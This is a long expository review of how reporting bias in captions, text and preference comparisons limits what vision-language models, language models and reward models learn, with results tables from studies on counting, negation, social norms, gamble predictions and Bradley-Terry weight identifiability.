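Kamath and colleagues searched four collections for words that express these things, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to discard phrases like "jeans under $25". LAION consists of web images with the text that page authors attached to them. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo are models that answer questions about images. Their figures are for their training data, which in LLaVA's case includes text that GPT-4 generated.

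| Training data | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions.

Some of these percentages are too low because the word lists were short. For position, the researchers searched only for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so the 0.1% leaves out phrases such as "behind" and "next to". For absence, they searched only for "not" and "n't". Those two made up about 30% of the negating words that van Miltenburg and colleagues found in Flickr30K, where "no" was the most common. If LAION is similar, the true figure for absence could be three times as high, but still well below 1%.

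The percentages can also make the data look scarcer than they are. The version of LAION in the table has about two billion captions, so even 0.1% is around two million examples. A model might be able to learn what "left of" means from that many if its training rewarded it for doing so.

### Adding data and parameters

Kamath and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP, a family of contrastive models trained on LAION. A contrastive model receives a batch of images and captions and learns to match each image with its own caption. To test one, researchers give it an image and several possible captions and see which one it matches most strongly with the image.

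The position test used photographs of two household objects, with one on, under, or to the left or right of the other. In the number test, the model had to give a count between two and ten. In the absence test, it had to choose the one true caption from four of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". In the time test, it had to decide whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event. People scored 100% on all four tests.

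The researchers tested 32 models, covering five model sizes, training sets of 80 million, 400 million and two billion pairs, and different lengths of training. Error on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, falls steeply as developers use more computation for training. Error on position and time did not fall, and error on absence fell very slightly, to around 87%. Accuracy on number improved, but the fitted curve implies that matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied model size and data size separately.

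The table below shows two of these models and some others from the study.

| Model | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP, large (ViT-H/14) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| OpenCLIP, small, with translated captions | 27.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
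| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

The OpenCLIP models did worse than guessing on questions about absence because they ignored the word "not". Three of the four captions in each question denied something visible in the picture. A model that recognises a red car but ignores the "not" will choose "not red", so improving its recognition makes it choose the wrong caption more often.

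Contrastive training helps explain why two million examples were not enough. If a batch contains only one picture of a cat and a dog, the model can match it with "a cat left of a dog" from the animals alone, so learning "left" doesn't help. Kamath and colleagues observe that captioners tend to mention position or number only after the main content, which is usually enough to identify the image. More captions of the same kind would add more examples that the model can match without learning position or number.

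The poor results could therefore come from scarce data, the training method, or both. Comparing the 32 models cannot separate these causes, because they were all trained the same way on the same kind of captions. LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo did better, but they differ from OpenCLIP in both training method and captions. For negation, *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the problem lies partly in how models compare images with text, and notes that it persisted after other researchers added negated captions to contrastive training. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, put more weight on data and trained CLIP models further on millions of synthetic captions containing negations.

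Captions from other languages did not help either. One of the small OpenCLIP models was also trained on non-English captions translated into English, which earlier research had found to improve image classification. It did worse on position, number and time than the model trained only on English captions. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these details. But equal omission would not explain a 20-point drop on number. The images for that test came from LAION, which may have favoured the English-only model. The model trained on translated captions also did slightly better on absence, though still worse than guessing.

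Comparisons of the captions themselves are better evidence, although they cover only negation and three closely related languages. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found only four images that captioners consistently described using a negation in more than one of English, Dutch and German. Captioners used negations in all three languages for only one of these images, a picture of a man with two prosthetic legs, whom they described as having no legs.

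### Asking for what captioners omit

Captioners might leave these things out because they are hard to see or to put into words. To test this, Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 COCO images under one of four sets of instructions. Three sets were the ones used for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (the captions collected for Molmo). In the fourth, which the researchers wrote themselves, they asked for all four kinds of information. The table gives the share of captions that contained each kind.

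| Kind of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Absence | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

When annotators were asked for them, mentions of absence rose from 2% under the COCO instructions to 52%, and mentions of time rose from 2% to 44%. Annotators could evidently see and express this information, so captions usually omit it because of reporting bias, not a limit of language. The COCO baseline for time is artificially low because those instructions tell annotators not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. However, the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which ask for counts and positions but not for time, produced no more mentions of time.

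Annotators mostly included only what the instructions asked for. Requiring longer captions was no substitute for asking for specific information. When the researchers kept the COCO instructions but required at least 50 words, 20% of captions mentioned position and 50% mentioned number, about twice as many as without the minimum, but none mentioned absence or time. The new instructions produced fewer mentions of position than PixMo's, perhaps because annotators had more to include.

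Anyone who asks for absences must also decide which ones are worth recording. In *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that existing datasets list mostly meaningless absences, such as a basketball that isn't there. Their dataset records only absences that matter for safety, such as a missing guard on an angle grinder.

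Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a large training set with their instructions, so they ran a smaller test on counting. They trained LLaVA-1.5 13B further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share in their annotators' captions. Its accuracy on counting rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised it to 50.7%.

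The gap between 50.7% and 54.4% is about 19 of the 507 questions, and each score comes from one training run. The extra examples were TallyQA questions about how many things are in a picture, not captions. The researchers balanced them across the numbers from two to ten, whereas most of the counts in their annotators' captions were two. The test shows that training on counting questions improves counting a little, but whether captions written on request would do the same remains untested.

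### How far the claim about scale holds

The title *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* claims more than the experiments show. The scaling curves cover only contrastive models, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such curves might not hold at much larger scales.

Flat or falling accuracy among small models may be a poor guide to the accuracy of much larger ones. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that generate answers on negated two-choice questions such as "Who did not write this book?" In some families, accuracy first fell with model size and then rose. The researchers suggest that small models ignore "not" but often can't answer the original question anyway. Somewhat larger ones may give the right answer to the original question, which is now wrong, while only the largest take the "not" into account. The researchers call the pattern a hint, and their best model,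 with 72 billion parameters, still dropped from 92.2% on the original questions to 72.7% on the negated ones.

GPT-4o, o1 and Qwen2-VL, whose developers do not disclose their training data, all scored above 90% on position in the tests by Kamath and colleagues. Qwen2-VL has only seven billion parameters, so its 98.3% cannot be due to exceptional size. It may have trained on more data, on data chosen to teach position, or on questions similar to the test. The first explanation would count against the title's claim and the second would support it, but outsiders cannot tell which is right. Absence remained hard for all three models, and GPT-4o scored below chance on it.

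Studies published in 2026 used newer models but different and often harder tests. Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026) gave more than 20 models 2,480 counting questions in *HoloCount*. In the Qwen3.5 family, average accuracy rose from 68.6% with 4 billion parameters to 75.9% with 27 billion. A version with 397 billion parameters, which uses only some of them at a time, reached 76.9%. Scale therefore helped these models, but by a shrinking amount. The largest version answered 92.9% of plain counting questions correctly.

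Models still have trouble counting large numbers of objects. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact count for 75% of the images with the fewest objects and 20% of those with the most. When Deng and colleagues asked it to count objects that were not in the picture, it correctly answered zero 55.2% of the time, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, did so 96.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that training for detailed description makes the strongest models too likely to report that an object is present.

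Results on spatial position depend heavily on the test and on whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Why Far Looks Up* (2026), turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score from 61.3% to 95.3% on a set of yes-or-no spatial questions. But *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered only 42.9% of the test's questions about spatial relationships correctly, compared with 88.6% for people.

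Reasoning also improved counting by 10.6 to 15.4 points across the Qwen3.5 models, more than the whole gain from increasing model size from 4 billion to 397 billion parameters. The training captions are the same whether or not a model reasons first, so missing captions cannot explain all the errors it makes without reasoning. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining models' internal representations, and attributes the failure to the step between what a model has encoded and the number it gives. However, *FewMMBench* (2026) found that prompting older open models to reason step by step mostly failed to improve their counting and often made it worse.

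### Why scale helped with typical colours

Larger language models recovered the typical colours of objects even though writers seldom mention them. Part of the contrast with models trained on captions may come from the sizes tested. The largest OpenCLIP models have about a billion parameters, and language models of that size did no better than word counts. The gains on colour appeared in language models with many billions. The training also differed, because a language model has to predict every word, including the "most" in "most bananas are yellow", while a contrastive model can skip any word it doesn't need to find the right picture.

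Counting objects in a picture also takes a different ability from knowing their usual colour. A model can learn the usual colour of bananas from one clear passage, or from many faint clues, and use it whenever someone asks. No text states how many bananas are in a new photograph, so the model has to pick them out and count them, and knowing the typical case can get in the way. Deng and colleagues tested models on generated pictures that contradicted common knowledge, such as a lobster with one claw. Many of the models were right only 20% to 40% of the time, apparently because they gave the usual number and disregarded the picture.

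Kamath and colleagues give a further reason, which applies to models that learn from images. A colour looks roughly the same on different objects, so a model that learns "yellow" from Vespas can recognise a yellow banana even if no caption ever called a banana yellow. Rare combinations therefore do little harm as long as the object and the colour are each common. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so learning one helps a model little with the other.

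This explanation fits time best. It fits number less well, since "three" means the same for light bulbs as for cats, although three bulbs and three cats don't share a visible patch the way two black things do. Number was also the only one of the four on which the OpenCLIP models clearly improved with scale. This may be because number combines more regularly than time does, or because LAION captions mention it at least eight times as often as any of the others.

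## What written text teaches models about human preferences

Models also learn from text what people want, approve of and tend to do. Omissions are harder to measure here than in image captions, because researchers can't look at a writer's preferences, as they can at an image, to see what the text leaves out. Instead, they compare models' estimates with what people report in surveys or do in experiments.

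In those comparisons, models estimate people's views on everyday manners well. They do worse at estimating how people choose between gambles and which motives people see in others, where they tend to portray people as more rational or more virtuous than they appear in the human data. Omission in text could contribute to these errors, but other explanations fit at least as well. Nearly all the models had also gone through later training, so the results don't directly measure reporting bias.

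### Values too obvious to discuss

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people seldom talk about some of their most important values. They can't put some into words and find others too obvious to discuss. Still others, he suggests, belong to the body rather than the conscious mind, such as keeping blood pressure and temperature within a healthy range. One of his examples is a self-driving car that can influence which injuries its occupants suffer in a crash. Few passengers would think to tell the car which parts of their body matter most to them. Miller, a professor, would want it to protect his eyes, brain and hands, while a dancer might care more about knees, ankles and spine.

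Miller argues from examples and doesn't measure how often text mentions any of these values. The argument is most convincing for the obvious values, which people omit for the same reason they omit the colour of bananas, but a model may still learn these from indirect evidence. The claim about the body is more doubtful, because doctors have written at length about healthy blood pressure, though perhaps not as something people say they want. Whether a body that regulates its own temperature has a "preference" also depends partly on how the word is defined.

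A related argument is that people write about broken norms more than kept ones. Gordon and Van Durme's word counts offer some support, since "was late" appears more often than "was on time". But nobody appears to have counted broken and kept norms across a large body of text and compared the totals with how often people break and keep those norms.

Even if the argument is right, the effect may do less harm than the overreporting of plane crashes. Someone who complains about a neighbour's blender at 5am shows that people disapprove of the noise as well as that it happened. From many such complaints, a model could learn accurately that people disapprove and still overestimate how often neighbours do it. Researchers therefore need to ask models about approval and behaviour separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) does this with dilemmas about whether to report someone,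 asking a model whether reporting is right, what people would do, and whether the model itself would report.

### Norms that people write down on request

Researchers can also collect norms by asking people for them. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers one-sentence descriptions of situations and asked for one to five rules of thumb about each. They told the workers to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old. One rule for "Punching someone" is "It is unacceptable to injure a person." The dataset contains 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations, and about 260,000 of them are distinct rules. For many of the rules, workers also judged how many people would agree and how much social pressure people feel to comply.

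People can evidently state norms when asked, just as captioners can mention what is absent from a picture. But Forbes and colleagues didn't check how often the same norms appear in ordinary text, so their dataset doesn't measure how much writers leave unstated.

The dataset may have inherited some reporting bias from its sources. About 71% of the situations came from an advice column and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where users ask whether they behaved badly. The rest came from short stories about everyday life. Workers were less likely to think of norms that people almost never break or argue about. They added what the original writers had left unsaid about each situation, but mostly for situations that someone had found worth writing about.

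The rules also reflect English-speaking North America. The dataset's public version doesn't include the workers' gender, age or income, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) had to request this information from the dataset's creators.

### Can a model already say what people want?

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) makes the opposing argument that models have learned ordinary human values well enough despite the omissions. Barnett directed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had written about a person who wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a building. A genie could grant this by throwing her out of it, because the person hadn't said that he also wanted her alive and unhurt.

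Barnett argues that GPT-4 largely avoids this mistake. It generally does what users intend, even when their literal words would allow something else, and it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome is good or bad and treat its answers as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as a human.

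Barnett summarizes MIRI's reply as saying that the main difficulty was always getting a system to act on human values, not getting it to understand them. A MIRI research agenda draws an analogy to evolution, in which people use contraception even though they know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction.

Barnett agrees that GPT-4 may not care about human values. He claims that MIRI used to regard specifying those values as a hard problem in its own right, and that GPT-4 is evidence that this problem is easier than MIRI thought. So the two sides could agree on everything GPT-4 has learned and still disagree about how much safer that makes it.

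For reporting bias, it matters more how accurate the value function has to be. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgement. But if developers trained another system to score highly on such a function, the training would favour any outcome that the function wrongly rated as good. The function could plausibly make such mistakes about values that people seldom state. Barnett's evidence is general experience with GPT-4, which can't rule out these mistakes.

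### Estimating what people find appropriate

More systematic evidence supports part of Barnett's argument. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. American participants, also 555 in number, rated how appropriate each behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 9, giving each scenario about 40 ratings.

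The researchers then asked four models to estimate the average rating. GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average and accounted for 89% of the variation between scenarios. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were off by 0.76 to 0.87 points. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any participant did, and the other three models were closer than at least 98% of participants.

The comparison with individuals favors the models, because they had to predict an average while each participant gave a personal rating. Someone who dislikes dancing in parks might rate it low without being wrong about the norm. Strimling and colleagues respond that people who rate appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard. Either way, the models' average errors are small for a ten-point scale.

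They also conclude that models can learn such norms from text alone, but the experiment doesn't establish this. All four models had gone through later training, which may have taught them what people consider appropriate. The scenarios also extend a study from 1974, and its results may have been in the models' training data.

When one model erred on a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction. All four overestimated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies. Participants rated it 4.57, while the models rated it between 6.11 and 7.53. The researchers suggest that books and films often show romance in cinemas but rarely show it annoying people nearby. That would be reporting bias, but they did not test this explanation.

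Other errors fit this explanation less well. All four models overestimated how acceptable it is to drink water at a job interview. People seem to have little reason to write about that, so if models judged whatever writers don't mention to be inappropriate, their estimates should have been too low. Three of the four underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church, perhaps because they misunderstood the question and took it to mean a private book, when participants were thinking of hymns and prayers.

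### Predicting what people choose

Models do worse when they have to predict behaviour. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. The textbook way to choose is by expected value, the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so it beats a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

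The researchers asked five models which gamble a participant would choose. The table shows the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
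| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices only loosely follow expected value, but GPT-4o predicted that they would follow it almost perfectly. The larger Llama model predicted people's choices better than the smaller one but also exaggerated people's rationality more. When asked to predict monkeys' choices, GPT-4o gave less rational answers, which were closer to the choices people had made.

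A model that names only the most likely choice will look more consistent than a group of people who disagree, which could exaggerate the gap between them. But Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked for the proportion of people who would choose each gamble.

They suggest that edited text may be part of the cause. Books, news articles and blog posts go through revisions that remove mistakes in reasoning, so a model's training text contains fewer mistakes than people make. This would be a form of omission, but other forms would have the opposite effect. A man who loses his house on a bet is more likely to get into the newspaper than one who declines the bet, and stories like his should make people look less rational.

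The results without step-by-step reasoning also count against editing as the main cause. The training text was the same, but without that reasoning GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated at only 0.41 with expected value, slightly below the figure for people, and on some problems it seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. A simpler explanation is that a model that reasons about a gamble calculates the expected values and bases its answer on them, a habit that later training on mathematics could well strengthen. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that newer models trained to reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise, but it examined the models' own choices and not their predictions about people.

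Text may also make people's decisions look more rational than they are. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues described choices between groups of sweets and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. People interpret one another's choices as if they were rational, even though their own choices often aren't. A model that learned from people's explanations of each other would therefore expect people to act more rationally than they do.

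### Inferring why people acted

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar idealisation in current models. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. Wu and Shi had models rate the doctor's possible motives on a six-point scale and compared the ratings with those of 867 people from earlier studies.

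When a fictional doctor reported fraud, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other Claude models gave him higher ratings than people did for concern for others, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and lower ratings for intent to harm the colleague, by 0.08 to 1.71 points. The doctor's true motives are unknown, and people may be too suspicious, so the study shows that the models differ from people but doesn't show that the models are wrong about whistleblowers.

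The gap was wider when nobody suggested any motives. In an earlier study of a similar story, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's written explanations mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%.

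To test whether Gemma's ratings understated the motives it represented internally, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect each motive in its activations. They used 70 everyday events, each written in four versions with a different motive in each. They put the classifiers' readings and Gemma's ratings on a common scale, where 1 matches texts that state the motive and 0 matches texts that state an opposing one. These are the results for a doctor who went to the compliance office.

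| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | -0.11 | -0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | -0.02 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the model's ratings matched the internal readings within the margin of error. The classifiers found little sign of suspicion, so the model was apparently not hiding any. For duty and concern for others, its ratings were far higher than the internal readings.

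Omission might explain the missing malice, since writers may not bother to mention the petty motives of someone who did the right thing, but Wu and Shi did not examine any training text. Omission does not explain the added virtue well, because it appeared in the ratings without a matching internal signal. Later training could have taught the model to speak well of people, but the researchers couldn't test this properly because the version of Gemma from before that training gave ratings too close together to be informative. That version's internal readings for intent to harm were no higher than the later version's, which is weak evidence that the malice was already missing after pretraining. All these measurements come from one 12-billion-parameter model, and a classifier of this kind can miss information that the model stores in another form.

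### Explanations that compete with omission

None of these studies measured how often the training text states the preference in question, so none can show that a model made an error because the text omitted that preference. Other work offers some evidence about the competing explanations.

*A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) reports that models' answers shift away from what is statistically likely and towards an ideal. The shift also occurred with new concepts introduced only in the prompt. Nobody had written about those concepts before, so the shift there can't come from facts that writers left out. The models may still have learned a general tendency to idealise from their training text, in which people often describe how things should be.

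Later training can distort a model's answers even when its knowledge is accurate. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), training models to follow instructions leaves them unable to give answers in the proportions they can describe. Such a model might state correctly that 30% of people prefer tea, then choose coffee nearly every time when it plays a hundred different people. A correct answer about people's preferences therefore doesn't guarantee matching behaviour, though MIRI's reply to Barnett concerns a more serious gap between knowing and acting.

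A third possibility is that some groups write far more of the text than others. If people in one country write most of it, a model could miss what others want even if every writer stated their preferences in full. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. People's preferences varied much more than the models' responses did, even within the United States. But later training can also make answers more uniform, and a comparison of finished models can't separate its effect from that of the text.

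Surveys reach people who write little or nothing online. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares four models' answers to 101 questions with those of World Values Survey respondents in 13 country-language combinations, including Arabic in Egypt and Hindi in India. Surveys also ask everyone the same questions, so respondents have less opportunity to leave out what seems obvious. But respondents can describe themselves as they would like to be, so a model that matched their answers perfectly might still mispredict what they do.

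## What a choice between two answers can reveal

In a survey, researchers can ask people directly what they value, but a reward model has to estimate this from raters' choices between answers. It can do so only for features on which the answers differ. If both answers are equally safe, the choice between them shows nothing about how much the rater values safety, and collecting more such choices doesn't help.

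This follows mathematically from the standard formula for learning from comparisons, so it needs no experiment to confirm it. The harm depends on how often real answers tie on something people care about. Researchers have measured how often this happens for a few features. In one experiment, common training methods learned almost nothing about two broad kinds of values because the answers hardly differed on them.

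### From choices to weights

The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The formula therefore allows raters to sometimes choose the worse answer.

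In the simplest version, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. If dₖ is the amount by which A exceeds B on feature k, and wₖ is the weight of that feature, then

r(A) − r(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts the weights to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the answers in some pairs differ only by one unit of politeness, and raters choose the politer answer 62% of the time, the best-fitting weight for politeness is 0.5, because the logistic function of 0.5 is about 62%.

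*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes this procedure as logistic regression on feature differences. In a real reward model, the features are numbers computed by a language model. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model produces 4,096 of them, and few correspond neatly to a quality with a name. Training usually changes the features as well as the weights. Three fixed, named features are enough to show the problem.

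### A weight that no number of comparisons can determine

Suppose raters' true weights are 1 for usefulness, 0.5 for politeness and 10 for safety, meaning the absence of dangerous advice. Suppose also that the two answers in every pair in the dataset are equally safe, perhaps because the model that wrote them almost never gives dangerous advice.

The safety weight is then multiplied by zero in every comparison, so it could be 10, 0 or −10 without changing the probability of any recorded choice. More comparisons make the estimates of the other two weights more precise but don't help estimate the safety weight. If each of 100,000 pairs differed only in usefulness, by one unit, the estimated weight for usefulness would typically be within 0.01 of its true value.

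The data do not determine the safety weight. No comparison changes it, so it stays at zero if training starts it there, and the penalty on large weights that developers often add would also bring it to zero. Real reward models start from a pretrained language model, which may give safety some other weight. This example assumes a weight of zero and a new answer that is two units more useful than its rival, equally polite and one unit less safe.

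| | True weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of usefulness | +2 | +2 |
| Contribution of politeness | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution of safety | −10 | 0 |
| Difference in score | −8 | +2 |
| Chance that a rater prefers the new answer | 0.03% | 88% |

Testing the reward model on more pairs from the same source would not reveal the error, because the two answers in each pair would again be equally safe and the model would predict the raters' choices almost perfectly. The error matters once RLHF begins, because the model will then give high scores to new answers that are more useful but less safe than the ones raters saw.

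A feature's weight can also remain undetermined even when the feature varies. If every extra unit of usefulness came with 100 extra words, the comparisons would determine their combined effect but not how much each contributed. Liu, Shi and Sun state the general rule that comparisons identify only the combinations of weights that change the difference between two scores. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well, and warns that the learned function may differ from the true one and fail in use.

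Other ways of learning from comparisons have the same limit. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that also uses how strongly raters prefer an answer, but its scores are comparable only where similar training comparisons connect them. If raters only compared answers within the same subject area, the scores would not show how answers from different areas compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) extends the point to direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model.

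Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the fitted weights approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. But their measure counts an error in a combination of weights according to how much the answers in each pair differ along that combination, so an error in the safety weight above would not count at all. They also prove that for any number of comparisons greater than one, there are cases where the highest-scoring answer is substantially worse than the best available one.

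Their remedy is pessimism, which means marking down answers the data contain little information about. In the example, a pessimistic system would avoid the new answer because the safety weight might be large. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual limit on how far a chatbot may drift from its starting point can provide this pessimism. Their guarantee for pessimism requires an assumption about coverage, roughly that the comparisons include enough information about the best answers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) makes its mathematics work with a coverage assumption that excludes any combination of weights on which all the pairs tie, and so rules out the example.

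### One informative pair in 10,000

In a large dataset, a few pairs will probably differ on safety by chance. Suppose one pair in 10,000 differs by one unit of safety and ties on everything else. A dataset of 100,000 pairs then contains about ten that are informative about safety, so the safety weight is identifiable in principle. If raters choose the safer answer all ten times, the probability of that result depends on the safety weight.

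| Safety weight | Probability of ten safe choices out of ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 93.5% |
| 10 | 99.95% |
| 50 | almost exactly 100% |

These ten choices indicate that the safety weight is positive, since a negative weight would make them even less likely than a weight of zero, but they don't show how large it is. The probability of the choices keeps rising as the weight grows, so the best-fitting weight is infinite, and weights of 5 and 50 fit almost equally well. By the conventional 95% standard, the choices rule out only weights below about 1.05. Even the answer in the first table remains in doubt, because at a weight of 1.05 its two extra units of usefulness would still outweigh its lost unit of safety.

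Something other than the raters' choices therefore has to set the size of the safety weight. It could be a penalty on large weights, or a limit on the weights' overall size, like the one Zhu and colleagues assume. With a fitted safety weight of 5, the reward model would correctly reject the answer in the first table. But it would give an answer that was six units more useful and one unit less safe than the alternative a 73% chance of being preferred, when the true chance is 1.8%.

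To estimate a weight of 10 from pairs like these, developers would need to see raters occasionally choose the less safe answer. At that weight, raters would do so about once in 22,000 informative pairs, or once in some 220 million comparisons. A single mistake by an inattentive rater among the ten choices would lower the estimate to about 2.2. Developers could learn far more from pairs in which the less safe answer is much more useful, though they would have to add such pairs on purpose. If the less safe answer were ten units more useful, raters would split evenly, and a few hundred such choices would be enough to estimate the weight fairly well.

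More data of the same kind helps here, as long as some pairs differ, whereas adding more text of the same kind doesn't change the bias in word counts. But the improvement is so slow that the choice of pairs matters much more than their number.

### Values on which the answers rarely differ

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares people's preferences with models' answers and provides direct evidence on ties in preference data. It uses two dimensions of values from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular ones, and the other contrasts economic and physical security ("survival" values) with self-expression.

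The researchers had 21 models answer everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and grouped each model's answers in sets of four, usually the most a rater sees at once. On average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

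They then tested whether training could teach a model to prefer each kind of value. The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which people were encouraged to discuss values. A judge built on GPT-4o replaced human raters and always chose the answer closer to one particular value. When the answers had been sampled independently, whether from one model or from 21, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as expected by chance. When the researchers deliberately made the answers differ in values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

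The prompts and the judge's aims were the same in both cases, so the answers must have made the difference. Using a judge also removed the inconsistency of human raters, but the judge made its own mistakes, agreeing with hand-made labels only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. The experiment shows that training can fail to pick up a preference when the answers don't vary enough. It doesn't show that this happens with values people find too obvious to mention, since people discuss religion and security openly.

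### What seven datasets can measure

The preferences a dataset could reveal depend on how its paired answers differ. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find these differences without choosing in advance which features to look for. They distinguish measurable preferences, which concern features that vary between the two answers, from expressed preferences, which concern features that predict the raters' choices.

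The method has three steps. First, the researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's list from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference with an average of four out of 32 learned features. Second, they use GPT-5 to describe each feature in words, based on pairs in which it is strong, and a smaller model to check the description on 300 other pairs. They drop features whose descriptions fail. Third, they estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant. The first two steps don't use the raters' choices, so developers can check what a dataset could measure before they pay anyone to rate it.

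Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table shows some of the features they found. LMArena is a website where users submit prompts and vote on models' answers. HH-RLHF is a dataset from Anthropic. Community Alignment, released with *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, contains model-written answers with deliberately varied values.

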